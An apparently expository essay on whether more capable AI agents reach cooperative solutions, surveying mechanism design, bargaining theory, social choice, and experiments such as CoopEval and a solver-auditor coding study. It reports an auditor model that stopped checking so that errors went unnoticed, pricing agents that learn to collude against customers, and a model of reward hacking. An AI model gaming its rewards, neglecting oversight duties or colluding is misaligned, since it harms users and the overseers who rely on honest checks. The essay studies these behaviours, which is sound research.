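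Agarwal and colleagues tested this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, wrote a single test meant to expose a bug, or declined. Standard tests determined whether the program worked. A controller chose one of eight reward schemes, the two models trained under it in turn, and the controller measured the result on other problems before choosing again. This cycle ran 80 times.

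Before training, the solver gave wrong programs in 62% of attempts at problems set aside for testing. This fell to 29% with the controller but stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards or with no auditor. The controller's error rate was 52% lower than that of the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 57% with the controller and 84% with simple fixed rewards, or 32% lower with the controller.

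Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. It mostly declined the right problems. When the researchers forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, it failed 99% of them. But it declined so many LiveCodeBench problems that it solved fewer overall than the solver trained with simple fixed rewards, and it scored below the untrained model on the designer's own scale of value.

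One of the fixed schemes failed as the theory predicts. As the solver improved, the auditor found fewer errors to earn rewards from. By the middle of training it chose not to test 99.7% of the time, so the remaining errors went unnoticed.

The evidence that the controller chose well is weaker. Each method had only one training run. The controller used each of the eight schemes between 8 and 11 times, and its final value estimates for all eight were nearly the same. None of the three alternatives switched schemes at random, so variety in the rewards may have mattered more than the controller's choices.

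### Stronger models

Both experiments used small or inexpensive models, and neither systematically varied the models' ability. More capable agents might respond to sanctions more reliably, because they can work out that collusion is unprofitable, but they might also be better at avoiding detection. In the market with Lin's numbers, a fine of 35% of profit deters collusion only if the chance of a fine each round is at least 56%, while a fine of the whole profit deters it if the chance is at least about 20%. Firms that learned to hide collusion well enough to bring the chance below the relevant threshold would have reason to resume it, and those better at calculating would be more likely to recognize this.

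A similar threshold applies to the solver and auditor. If checks catch only one wrong answer in five, a penalty of 4 can't deter a solver that gains 1 from bluffing, even if the auditor checks every answer. The designer could raise the penalty, but no penalty works if the checks flag correct answers as often as wrong ones. The programming experiment avoided this problem because the researchers had tests that settled whether each program worked, but nobody has such tests for many of the tasks that people will want stronger models to do.

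Agarwal and colleagues propose, but have not tested, sending every answer that the auditor flags to a more reliable judge, along with a random sample of the rest, so that an auditor can't hide errors by staying silent. They did test the 7-billion-parameter solver with a 3-billion-parameter auditor. The pair scored 0.17 on the designer's scale, compared with 0.1 for a solver that always declines. A somewhat weaker auditor can therefore be useful when tests settle who is right, but the experiment doesn't show whether this holds when the auditor is much weaker than the solver or the judge can be fooled.

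## Whether more intelligence helps agents reach joint solutions

The drivers on the two roads could each save a quarter of an hour without any designer if those on the narrow road paid the others to take the wide one. They would have to find this plan, learn what an hour is worth to each of them, trust one another to keep to the deal, and agree on how to divide the gain. Intelligence helps most with finding a plan. It helps less with the other three steps, because somebody can often gain by lying, cheating or holding out for a larger share, and a more intelligent agent notices these opportunities sooner.

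### Bargaining at no cost

The case for optimism starts with the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which describes a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighboring farm. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops each year. Suppose it would earn the rancher $2 after his other costs. If the law makes him pay for the damage, he won't keep the steer. If the law doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he will accept anything over $2. He keeps two steers in both cases. If the third steer earned $4, he would keep it under either law, so the law affects who pays whom but not how many cattle he keeps.

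Coase concluded that if bargaining were free, people would always rearrange their rights when this raised the value of what they produced. Economists call this the Coase theorem, though Medema (2020) points out in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase didn't intend to offer a theorem and regarded free bargaining as a fiction. In practice, Coase wrote, people have to find out whom to deal with, state their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. These transaction costs often exceed the gain from rearranging rights. They also help explain why firms exist, since a manager can decide how to reorganize work instead of bargaining with everyone involved.

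Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do most of this work very cheaply. An agent can run hundreds of negotiations at once and continue them for months, because negotiating uses computing power instead of its owner's time. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, says AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines a delivery truck approaching a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent asks a high price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent either pays it or picks another route, so the city doesn't need a ban.

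Easier bargaining also creates problems. Shahidi and colleagues note that when applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive too many applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Sellers may also respond to better shoppers by making prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making comparison easy, but it mostly didn't.

### Finding a joint solution

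Searching for a good plan is mostly computation, and AI systems are already good at it when one program controls every agent. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) used a game in which ten agents pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Cleaning puts the cleaner at a disadvantage but benefits everyone. One language model wrote a single program to run all ten agents, while a second, Claude Opus 4.6, kept improving the first model's instructions and tools. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the program, the group's reward per step rose from an average of 1.93 to about 3.2.

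When Gallego changed the goal to helping the worst-off agent, the second model introduced a rota for cleaning. The worst-off agent's total rose from below −80 to 290, and the group as a whole lost only about 1%. Gallego stresses that this is joint optimization and not an equilibrium. If the agents chose for themselves, one would gain by skipping its turn to clean, because it could still eat the apples.

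If nobody can enforce a deal, the agents need a plan that is also an equilibrium, and equilibria can be hard to find. In work published in 2009, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that computing any equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that this holds even with two players. No known method solves PPAD-complete problems quickly in every case. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. These results concern the worst case, and many real games are easier.

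A mediator can make joint solutions much easier to reach. If a trusted party privately advises each agent what to do, and no agent gains by ignoring the advice, the result is a *correlated equilibrium*. For a game small enough to write out in full, a linear program can find the best one. So a group may gain more by setting up a mediator than by becoming better at calculating.

Agents also have to find each other. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* describes a gathering in California where five hundred people each had an AI agent looking for useful meetings and small bargains with the others. This is a promising use for AI because people rarely have a reason to avoid being matched with a deal that would benefit them, although they do have a reason to conceal how much they would gain.

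### Learning what others want

An AI agent can learn a good deal about its user, including preferences the user has never stated. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a home buyer who keeps favoring houses with large windows near parks. They expect this knowledge to make practical some matching methods that now fail because people can't rank thousands of options.

Learning about the other side is harder, because in a negotiation each side may gain by misleading the other. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that this can lead to war even when everyone reasons perfectly. Each side loses something by fighting, so there should be a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. State A would win a war with probability 60%, and each state would suffer losses of 10 from the fighting. A expects 50 from war and B expects 30, so any division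 that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both.

Now suppose that A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, which could be either 10 or 30, and can make only one offer. B will accept 30 in the first case and 10 in the second. If A offers 30, it keeps 70 for certain. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 when B's cost is high, but gets a war worth 50 when B's cost is low. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is high, the low offer is worth

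0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74.

So A makes the low offer and accepts a 40% risk of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would announce the same thing if its cost were high.

Neither state has made a mistake, so better reasoning wouldn't help, but A would make an acceptable offer if it knew B's cost. Intelligence can therefore reduce the risk if it makes agents better at reading the evidence, though it may also make them better at concealment. Fearon cites a historian who suggested that Russia may have held Japan's army in contempt before their war of 1904–5 because that army was deliberately secretive. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof that a buyer and a seller must sometimes miss a worthwhile trade rests on the same conflict between honesty and advantage.

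### Trusting others to keep the deal

Two states that know everything about each other may still fight if they can't commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose a disputed territory yields 100 in each of two years, and whoever wins a war this year keeps it for both years. State A would win this year with probability 80%, but B is growing stronger, and next year A's chance will be only 20%. Each side loses 10 by fighting.

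If A attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If it waits, B can give it at most 100 this year. Next year B could get 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 by fighting, so B won't leave A more than 30. A expects at most 130 from peace, so it attacks. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 80 each year, since A would get 160 instead of 150, and B 40 instead of 30. But A knows that B would have no reason to honor the deal in the second year.

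Fearon considered a third cause of war, disputes over things that can't be divided, such as which prince should sit on a throne. He found it less convincing, because states can usually offer compensation or take turns. Powell (2006) later argued that these disputes are really commitment problems. The two sides could settle the succession by drawing lots, for instance, if each trusted the other not to fight after losing.

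*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence. A state close to a decisive lead can't easily make a credible promise not to use it, which gives its rivals a reason to strike first. More capable technology makes the trust problem worse here, because it increases the shift in power and so makes the promise harder to believe.

Agents that meet repeatedly can cooperate without a binding promise. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout gives an agent an expected total of 2/(1 − δ), and defecting at once gives 3 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating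 is at least as good if δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, the totals are 10 and 7. Agents need some foresight to see this, but foresight doesn't help them cooperate if they are unlikely to meet again.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Software agents have another way to earn trust, even if they meet only once. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other before choosing. Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Both cooperate and get 2. If one player submitted a different program instead, the other player's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1. Since neither player can gain by switching, Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*.

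Checking for identical text is fragile, since one extra space would make the two programs defect. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues described a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both will find their proofs and cooperate. This holds even if different people wrote the programs in different ways.

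Caspar Oesterheld published a simpler method in 2019. The program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two of these programs play each other, the nested simulations eventually reach one that cooperates outright, and all the others copy it. A program that always defects would get 3 in 5% of games against this one and 1 in the rest, or 1.1 on average, instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

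More intelligent agents could be better at working out what a program will do, but they also need access to the program and proof that the other side will run it. This is difficult with today's AI models because their behavior comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet read like a short program. The easiest case is two copies of one model, provided each can confirm that the other is a copy and hasn't been given different instructions. Even then, bad equilibria remain, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither gains by changing its own.

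*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* lists understanding the world as one requirement for mutually beneficial deals. Another is technology for checking that others will keep an agreement without exposing their private data. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other.

### Dividing the gain

Coase gives another example in which the rancher is liable for damage. A field earns the farmer $2 a year, but the rancher has to pay $3 for the crops his cattle destroy there. Together they would gain $1 if the rancher paid the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field empty. Coase wrote that the payment in a similar deal would depend on the "shrewdness" of the two as bargainers. If both become shrewder, the gain is still $1, and they may use up more of it haggling.

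Coase also saw that a rancher might enlarge his herd just to get a bigger payment for reducing it. He regarded such moves as preliminaries that don't affect the final outcome. They can still be wasteful, and an agent that plans well may think of more of them.

With many parties, the main difficulty is getting people to join a bargain. If the other drivers carry out their bargain on the two roads, a driver who stays out and keeps using the narrow road spends half an hour and pays nobody, while those who join give up the equivalent of three quarters of an hour. So every driver would rather leave the bargain to others, and clever drivers would see this at once. One can save Coase's conclusion by calling such refusals a transaction cost, but faster communication doesn't reduce that cost.

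The drivers could agree that the deal takes effect only if everyone signs. Each driver would then lose 1/4 by refusing, but anyone whose signature is essential could demand extra for it. Krier proposes a way around holdouts for homeowners whose consent a developer needs. Each owner privately states the least they would accept, software combines these figures into a single offer, and every owner receives the same price. Krier argues that owners then do best by answering honestly, because overstating their minimum can prevent the deal and can't raise their payment.

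That isn't true in general. Suppose nine of ten homeowners would accept 10 each, the tenth needs 20, and the developer would pay up to 300 in total. If every owner is paid the highest price anyone states, honest owners get 20 each. But if the tenth claims to need 25, the deal still goes through and that owner gets 25. Fixing the price in advance would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but a price of 15 would lose a deal that could have benefited everyone. Krier's other remedy, a tax on the price that owners claim, discourages exaggeration but may also lead them to understate their real price.

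The initial assignment of rights also matters. Krier accepts that somebody has to decide whether residents have a right to quiet or their neighbors have a right to make noise, and that this decision makes one side richer. The decision is political, and agents that bargain well will start from whatever is decided.

### Six models and four dilemmas

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents reach joint solutions under different rules. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three related games: a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers told every model to maximize its own points.

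The models played each game once with no help, and then under several *cooperation mechanisms*. With repetition, there was an 80% chance after each round that they would play the same partner again. With reputation, they changed partners but saw records of what their new partners had done. A mediator was a plan, known to everyone, that could choose for any player who delegated to it. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegated, and defect for a player who delegated alone. A contract set payments between the players. If a defector has to pay 2 to a partner who cooperated, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

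The table shows average payoffs, on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of simulated selection, in which the models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners included | 0.23 | not tested |
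| Reputation, with partners' records only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, was the only one that often cooperated. It did so about half the time in most of the games, and the others exploited it. GPT-4o also had the lowest payoff with a mediator, even though cooperation was now advantageous. It got 0.24, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.2 and 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning. Sometimes GPT-4o worked out that delegating to the mediator was its best choice but chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

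These results suggest that greater ability makes agents better at following their incentives, whether or not those incentives favor cooperation. Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason cooperated less than others. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defected with or without reasoning when they had no incentive to cooperate. Gemini did about equally well under mediators with reasoning switched on or off, so thinking for longer made little difference. But the six models differ in training as well as ability, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of intelligence.

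Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four kinds of mechanism, though with reputation the strongest version of the proof needs the longer records. They also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four. The scores therefore reflect which equilibrium the models found as well as what the rules allowed. With reputation, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, and showing them more history made the results worse. GPT-5.2 also regularly failed to choose stag in a stag hunt, where cooperating is already an equilibrium.

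The rise to nearly full cooperation under selection is encouraging because it means cooperative models outcompeted the rest once a mechanism was in place. But the games were very small, and the prompt listed every payoff, so no model had to discover what the others wanted. The software also carried out every contract automatically.

### Intelligence and cooperation among people

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos ran a cleaner test of intelligence's effect, using human players. They gave people a reasoning test, split them into groups with higher and lower scores, and had the members of each group play repeated games with one another for money.

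In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a high chance of another round, groups with higher and lower intelligence scores began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose to almost 100% in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the lower-scoring ones. The gap built up from small but persistent differences in how people responded when a partner had cooperated. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round, the gap disappeared. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also raised cooperation, but only for a while.

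The higher-scoring players cooperated more only when the future was long enough to reward it, so they weren't simply nicer. This fits the results for AI models, although repetition gave the people time to learn and correct their mistakes. The result provides little evidence about bargains among strangers who won't meet again, or about groups in which some members are far more intelligent than others.

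### Joint solutions that harm outsiders

A cartel is also a joint solution. Two firms that both keep their prices high earn more than if they compete, and their customers pay more. For the firms, cutting prices is like defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, so anything that raised cooperation in *CoopEval* could also help them collude.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that quite simple algorithms can learn to collude. They let pricing programs compete in a simulated market, where each learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude, but they typically ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival responded by cutting its own, and the two then gradually returned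 to the high price. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, though it took them hundreds of thousands of rounds.

Some evidence of this comes from outside simulations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German gas stations and inferred from changes in pricing patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Profit margins rose at stations that had competitors nearby. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software, which suggests that it weakened competition rather than just improving each station's forecasts.

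In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point to newer cases, including language-model pricing agents that settle on high prices by themselves. Another case is Lin and colleagues' Cournot experiment, in which the firms divided a market. Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach such outcomes, because they start with knowledge of how markets work.

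Cartels have long struggled to find each other's limits, detect cheating and punish it, and competition law deliberately makes this harder by refusing to enforce their contracts. Easier bargaining would help cartels, just as it would help the rancher and the farmer. Krier hopes that the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition to bargain with a polluting factory, and customers might form one to bargain with a cartel. But customers who stay out would still get the lower prices, so each has a reason to leave the bargaining to the others.

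### One optimizer or many

Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers are building AI in a way that will make it bad at cooperating, however capable it becomes. They call the approach solipsistic because developers train a system on fixed data and score it on fixed tests, as though its surroundings would stay the same after release. But people, institutions and other AI systems respond to it. In one of their examples, reservation agents make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and diners find empty tables in restaurants that are fully booked. Each system does its job, but the more heavily it exploits a pattern, the faster others respond in ways that destroy the pattern.

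Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could predict these responses, because nobody has data on how the world reacts to a system that has never existed, and because others will react to the prediction itself. The second reason is weaker than it looks. An equilibrium is a prediction that stays true when everyone knows it, so the toll-setter on the two roads can announce the toll and still forecast the traffic. The harder problems are that a game may have many equilibria and that a designer may lack the private information needed to work them out.

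They also argue that people may reject even a good outcome if it is imposed on them, because they had no chance to contest it. Being more intelligent doesn't give a system people's consent, though it might help the system see that it needs their consent.

Their paper offers an argument but no experiment, and the results in *CoopEval* give some reason to doubt the claim in their title. Developers had trained the models in *CoopEval* largely by the methods that Trivedi and colleagues criticize, yet models instructed to act selfishly still proposed and accepted contracts that made them cooperate. The experiment gave them a way to enforce contracts, which they had lacked. This result supports the paper's practical advice to design institutions along with agents better than it supports the claim that a superintelligence built in the usual way would be unlikely to cooperate.

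Trivedi and colleagues also consider an opposing view, which they trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On this view, many interacting agents can race, collude or deadlock, while a single well-aligned optimizer avoids these problems because it has nobody to coordinate with. Gallego's apple-picking game illustrates the appeal of this view. When one program controlled all ten pickers, the dilemma became a scheduling problem, which the program solved. The program also had full access to the state of the game, and the pickers had no preferences to hide.

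That advantage extends only to what the optimizer controls. A single AI system released among people and firms would still have to deal with agents who know things it doesn't and who respond to what it does. It could remove the problem only by taking over their decisions, and even then it would have to find out what they wanted. Trivedi and colleagues add that a single optimizer is a single point of failure. Ten competing agents with slightly wrong goals may limit the harm that any one of them does, but no other agent is in a position to correct a lone optimizer whose goal is slightly wrong.

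## Which goals can be specified for the whole system

A lone optimizer and a designer who steers through incentives both need a goal for the whole system. But the people affected may disagree about the goal, there may be no mechanism to achieve it, the designer may be able to measure only part of it, and what is measured may stop tracking the goal once agents respond to the measure.

### Combining people's rankings

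A designer that simply has its own goal doesn't have to reconcile anyone's preferences. One that wants the goal to reflect what people in the system prefer needs a rule for combining their rankings of the options. Arrow's theorem, which underlies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite result on honest voting, shows that with three or more options no such rule can meet five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states them roughly as follows:

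- the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have
- it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle
- if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees
- there is no one person whose preferences always prevail
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, avoids the cycles that majority votes can produce, but it violates the last condition. Suppose five residents rank three projects, and a project gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three residents rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins by 7 points to 6. If the two residents then move C to last place and rank the projects B, A, C, A wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

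Maskin (2024) argues in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* that this last condition is too strong. His weaker version lets the group's ranking of two options also depend on how many other options each person places between them, which is a rough sign of how strongly they prefer one to the other. The Borda count satisfies this weaker condition, so the impossibility no longer holds. The first condition can also be too strong. If a group is dividing a pie and everyone is known to want as much as possible, the rule doesn't have to handle people who want less.

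### Adding up utilities

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, got further by considering preferences over gambles. Suppose that each person, and the designer too, ranks gambles by the average of some utility, and that the designer agrees whenever everyone has the same preference. Then the designer's utility W must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities:

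W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

The designer must be indifferent whenever everyone else is, so W can depend only on people's utilities. A coin flip between two outcomes gives each person the average of their two utilities, and it must give the designer the average of the two values of W. Only a weighted sum of utilities, plus a constant, meets both conditions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the designer departs only slightly from unanimous preferences, W is still close to a weighted sum.

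The theorem doesn't determine which weights the designer should use. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) also discusses Amartya Sen's objection that these utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and may not measure how well off they are. Someone who turns down an even chance of $1,000 in favor of a certain $500 may simply dislike risk. Mongin and Pivato think further assumptions could justify treating these utilities as measures of welfare, but each set of assumptions needs its own defense.

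Another objection is that W does not measure how fairly a choice is made. Suppose two people equally need the only dose of a medicine. With equal weights, W is the same whether the designer flips a coin or simply gives the dose to one of them, but many people would consider the coin flip fairer.

AI researchers have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that an AI system serving many people should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes this approach on practical, political and philosophical grounds. It also points out that the theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs.

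### People with different beliefs

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example of two people with different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. But a robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities can't follow it. Whatever the cake's color, such a robot gives it to Alice if her share of the weight is more than two thirds, gives it to Bob if her share is less than one third, and splits it if her share is in between.

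Critch and Russell prove that a policy which nobody could improve for one person without making it worse for another must maximize

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

E₁ is the utility Alice would expect given what the robot has seen, and P₁ is the probability she originally gave to the robot seeing it. E₂ and P₂ are the same for Bob. The starting weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed, but the robot gives more weight to the current expectations of whoever predicted better. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice has 90% of the weight and gets the cake. If each had been only 60% sure, the bet would have been worth 18 to each, and the robot would have split the cake.

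The shift can become extreme over time. If Alice gives each day's observation a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.6, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of about 315 in 20 days. Bob accepts this policy at the start because he expects the shift to favor him. He may feel differently later, and Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if people still honor it once the bets are settled.

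Whether a designer should respect this kind of agreement is also debatable. Alice and Bob both favor the bet, but for incompatible reasons. Whatever the color, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40. A designer that cares about results and weights Alice and Bob equally would split the cake. Mongin and Pivato explain that judging policies by what people expect is compatible with judging them by results when everyone agrees on the probabilities, but generally not otherwise. Letting people be unsure of their own probabilities doesn't remove the conflict. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that under two conditions about unanimity, a group can respect everyone's preferences only if they all share a single probability estimate.

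### King Solomon's problem

Suppose the designer's goal depends on something that the agents know and the designer doesn't. In the Bible, two women claim the same baby, and King Solomon offers to cut it in half. One woman begs him to give the baby to the other instead, and he concludes that she must be the mother. If the impostor had seen through the trick, she would have begged too, and Solomon couldn't have used it to tell which woman was the mother.

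The two women, Anna and Beth, both know which of them is the mother. The mother would rather give the baby up than see it die, while the impostor would rather see it die than let the mother have it.

| | If Anna is the mother | If Beth is the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's ranking | Anna gets the baby, Beth gets it, it dies | Anna gets the baby, it dies, Beth gets it |
| Beth's ranking | Beth gets the baby, it dies, Anna gets it | Beth gets the baby, Anna gets it, it dies |

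Solomon wants full implementation, with "give the baby to its mother" as the only equilibrium outcome. In 1977 Maskin found a condition that any fully implementable rule must meet, now called *Maskin monotonicity*. If the rule selects outcome x and preferences then change, it must still select x unless someone now prefers an outcome to x that they didn't prefer to it before.

Solomon's rule violates this condition. If Anna is the mother, the rule selects "Anna gets the baby". If Beth is the mother instead, that outcome is still Anna's favorite, and it has risen from last to second in Beth's ranking. The condition requires the rule to keep selecting that outcome, but the rule gives the baby to Beth.

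The violation rules out every mechanism. Suppose some mechanism has an equilibrium in which Anna, the true mother, gets the baby. This is Beth's least favorite outcome, so she must be unable to change it by acting differently, or she would. If the women behave the same way when Beth is the mother, Anna gets her favorite outcome and Beth still can't change it. So giving the baby to Anna, now the impostor, is also an equilibrium.

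Payments can solve this problem. Suppose the mother would pay up to 100 for the baby and the impostor up to 50. Solomon knows these amounts but not which woman is the mother. He asks Anna whether the baby is hers. If she says no, Beth gets the baby. If she says yes, Beth can accept the claim or challenge it. If Beth challenges it, she gets the baby and pays 75, and Anna pays a fine of 5.

If Anna is the mother, Beth won't pay 75 for something worth 50 to her, so Anna can safely say yes. If Beth is the mother, she will challenge, so Anna says no to avoid the fine. In both cases the mother gets the baby and nobody pays anything. Jacob Glazer and Ching-to Albert Ma published a solution of this kind in 1989.

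The solution relies on a stricter kind of equilibrium, called *subgame perfect*, in which agents never make threats they wouldn't want to carry out. Otherwise, Beth the impostor could threaten to challenge no matter what. If Anna believed her, she would give up the baby to avoid the fine, and Beth would never have to carry it out.

H. Reiju Mihara showed in 2012 that Solomon doesn't need to know how much each woman values the baby. He can hold an auction in which the higher bidder pays the lower bid, and charge each woman a fee of 5 if both take part. If only one takes part, she gets the baby free. The mother gains by taking part whatever the impostor does, since even against a bid of 50 she gains 100 − 50 − 5 = 45. The impostor foresees that she would lose the auction and still pay the fee, so she doesn't take part.

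Payments also make the original rule pass Maskin's test. If Anna is the mother, she would rather have the baby than 75 in money. If she is the impostor, she would rather have the money. As the impostor, she therefore has a new reason to object to an outcome in which she gets the baby, so the rule no longer has to select it. Passing the test matters because Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that when a goal fails it, a multi-step mechanism for that goal can have a bad equilibrium if the agents are even slightly unsure of the facts they are all supposed to know.

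Maskin also proved that, with three or more agents, his condition is sufficient if the rule accepts any outcome that everyone, or everyone but one, ranks first. But many reasonable goals fail Maskin's condition. The Borda count fails it in the example of the five residents, because project B stopped winning without falling in anyone's ranking.

### When the best bonus is zero

Designers often see only part of what they care about, so they reward a *proxy measure*, something observable that stands in for the goal. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that it can be best not to reward a measured task at all.

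Suppose a teacher spends m hours drilling students for a test and u hours on everything else, such as teaching them to reason. The school can measure only the drilling, through test scores. Both kinds of work are essential, and their value to the school is 2√(mu). The teacher likes to work eight hours a day, and working more or less costs the teacher ½(m + u − 8)². If the school pays a bonus of b for each hour of drilling, on top of a salary, the teacher maximizes

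bm − ½(m + u − 8)².

With no bonus, the teacher works eight hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the school can ask for four hours of each. This is worth 8 to the school. With any positive bonus, moving an hour from other teaching to drilling earns the teacher b and takes no extra effort. The teacher therefore drills all day, for 8 + b hours, and the value to the school falls to zero. A penalty for drilling would be just as bad, because the teacher would stop drilling altogether. The best bonus is therefore zero. The school loses very little by offering none, since the first best, nine hours evenly divided, has a net value of 8.5.

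The collapse is sudden because the teacher has no preference between the two kinds of work. In less extreme cases, a small bonus helps if the measured work it adds is worth more than the unmeasured work it displaces. If each extra hour of drilling displaces half an hour of other teaching, the bonus helps only when the hour of drilling is worth more than the half hour of other teaching. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing the work between people. A tutor could earn a bonus for drilling while a salaried teacher did the rest, so that effort couldn't move from one task to the other.

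### Incomplete contracts and AI agents

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that an AI system's reward function is incomplete in the same way. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't cover the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker's contract wouldn't cover the vase either, but the worker would walk around it, because laws and social norms fill the gaps in the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems need a way to draw on those laws and norms too, since even better-written rewards will always leave gaps.

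Wang and Huang apply Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026). In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, such as accuracy and clarity, and the designer measures only some of them. Training has partly given the agent the designer's goal, but the agent also responds to the measured rewards. They prove that it puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities. If two qualities matter equally but only one is measured, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured one instead of half, assuming that it gives equal weight to the designer's goal and the measured reward and that returns rise with the square root of effort.

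They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain more tools, because the designer has to check how well each tool works with every other. If every pair of tools matters, 10 tools create 55 qualities to check, and 100 tools create 5,050. A designer that can check five qualities per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

Wang and Huang's model doesn't support their conclusion that the distortion grows without limit. If the designer measured nothing, the agent would care about every quality in the right proportion, like the teacher with no bonus. The result depends on how large the rewards are. The table continues the example with equally important qualities and shows how much of the first-best value is lost in two cases. In the first, the reward for each measured quality equals its true value. In the second, the designer takes a reward equal to the value of all the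 qualities and divides it among the few it measures.

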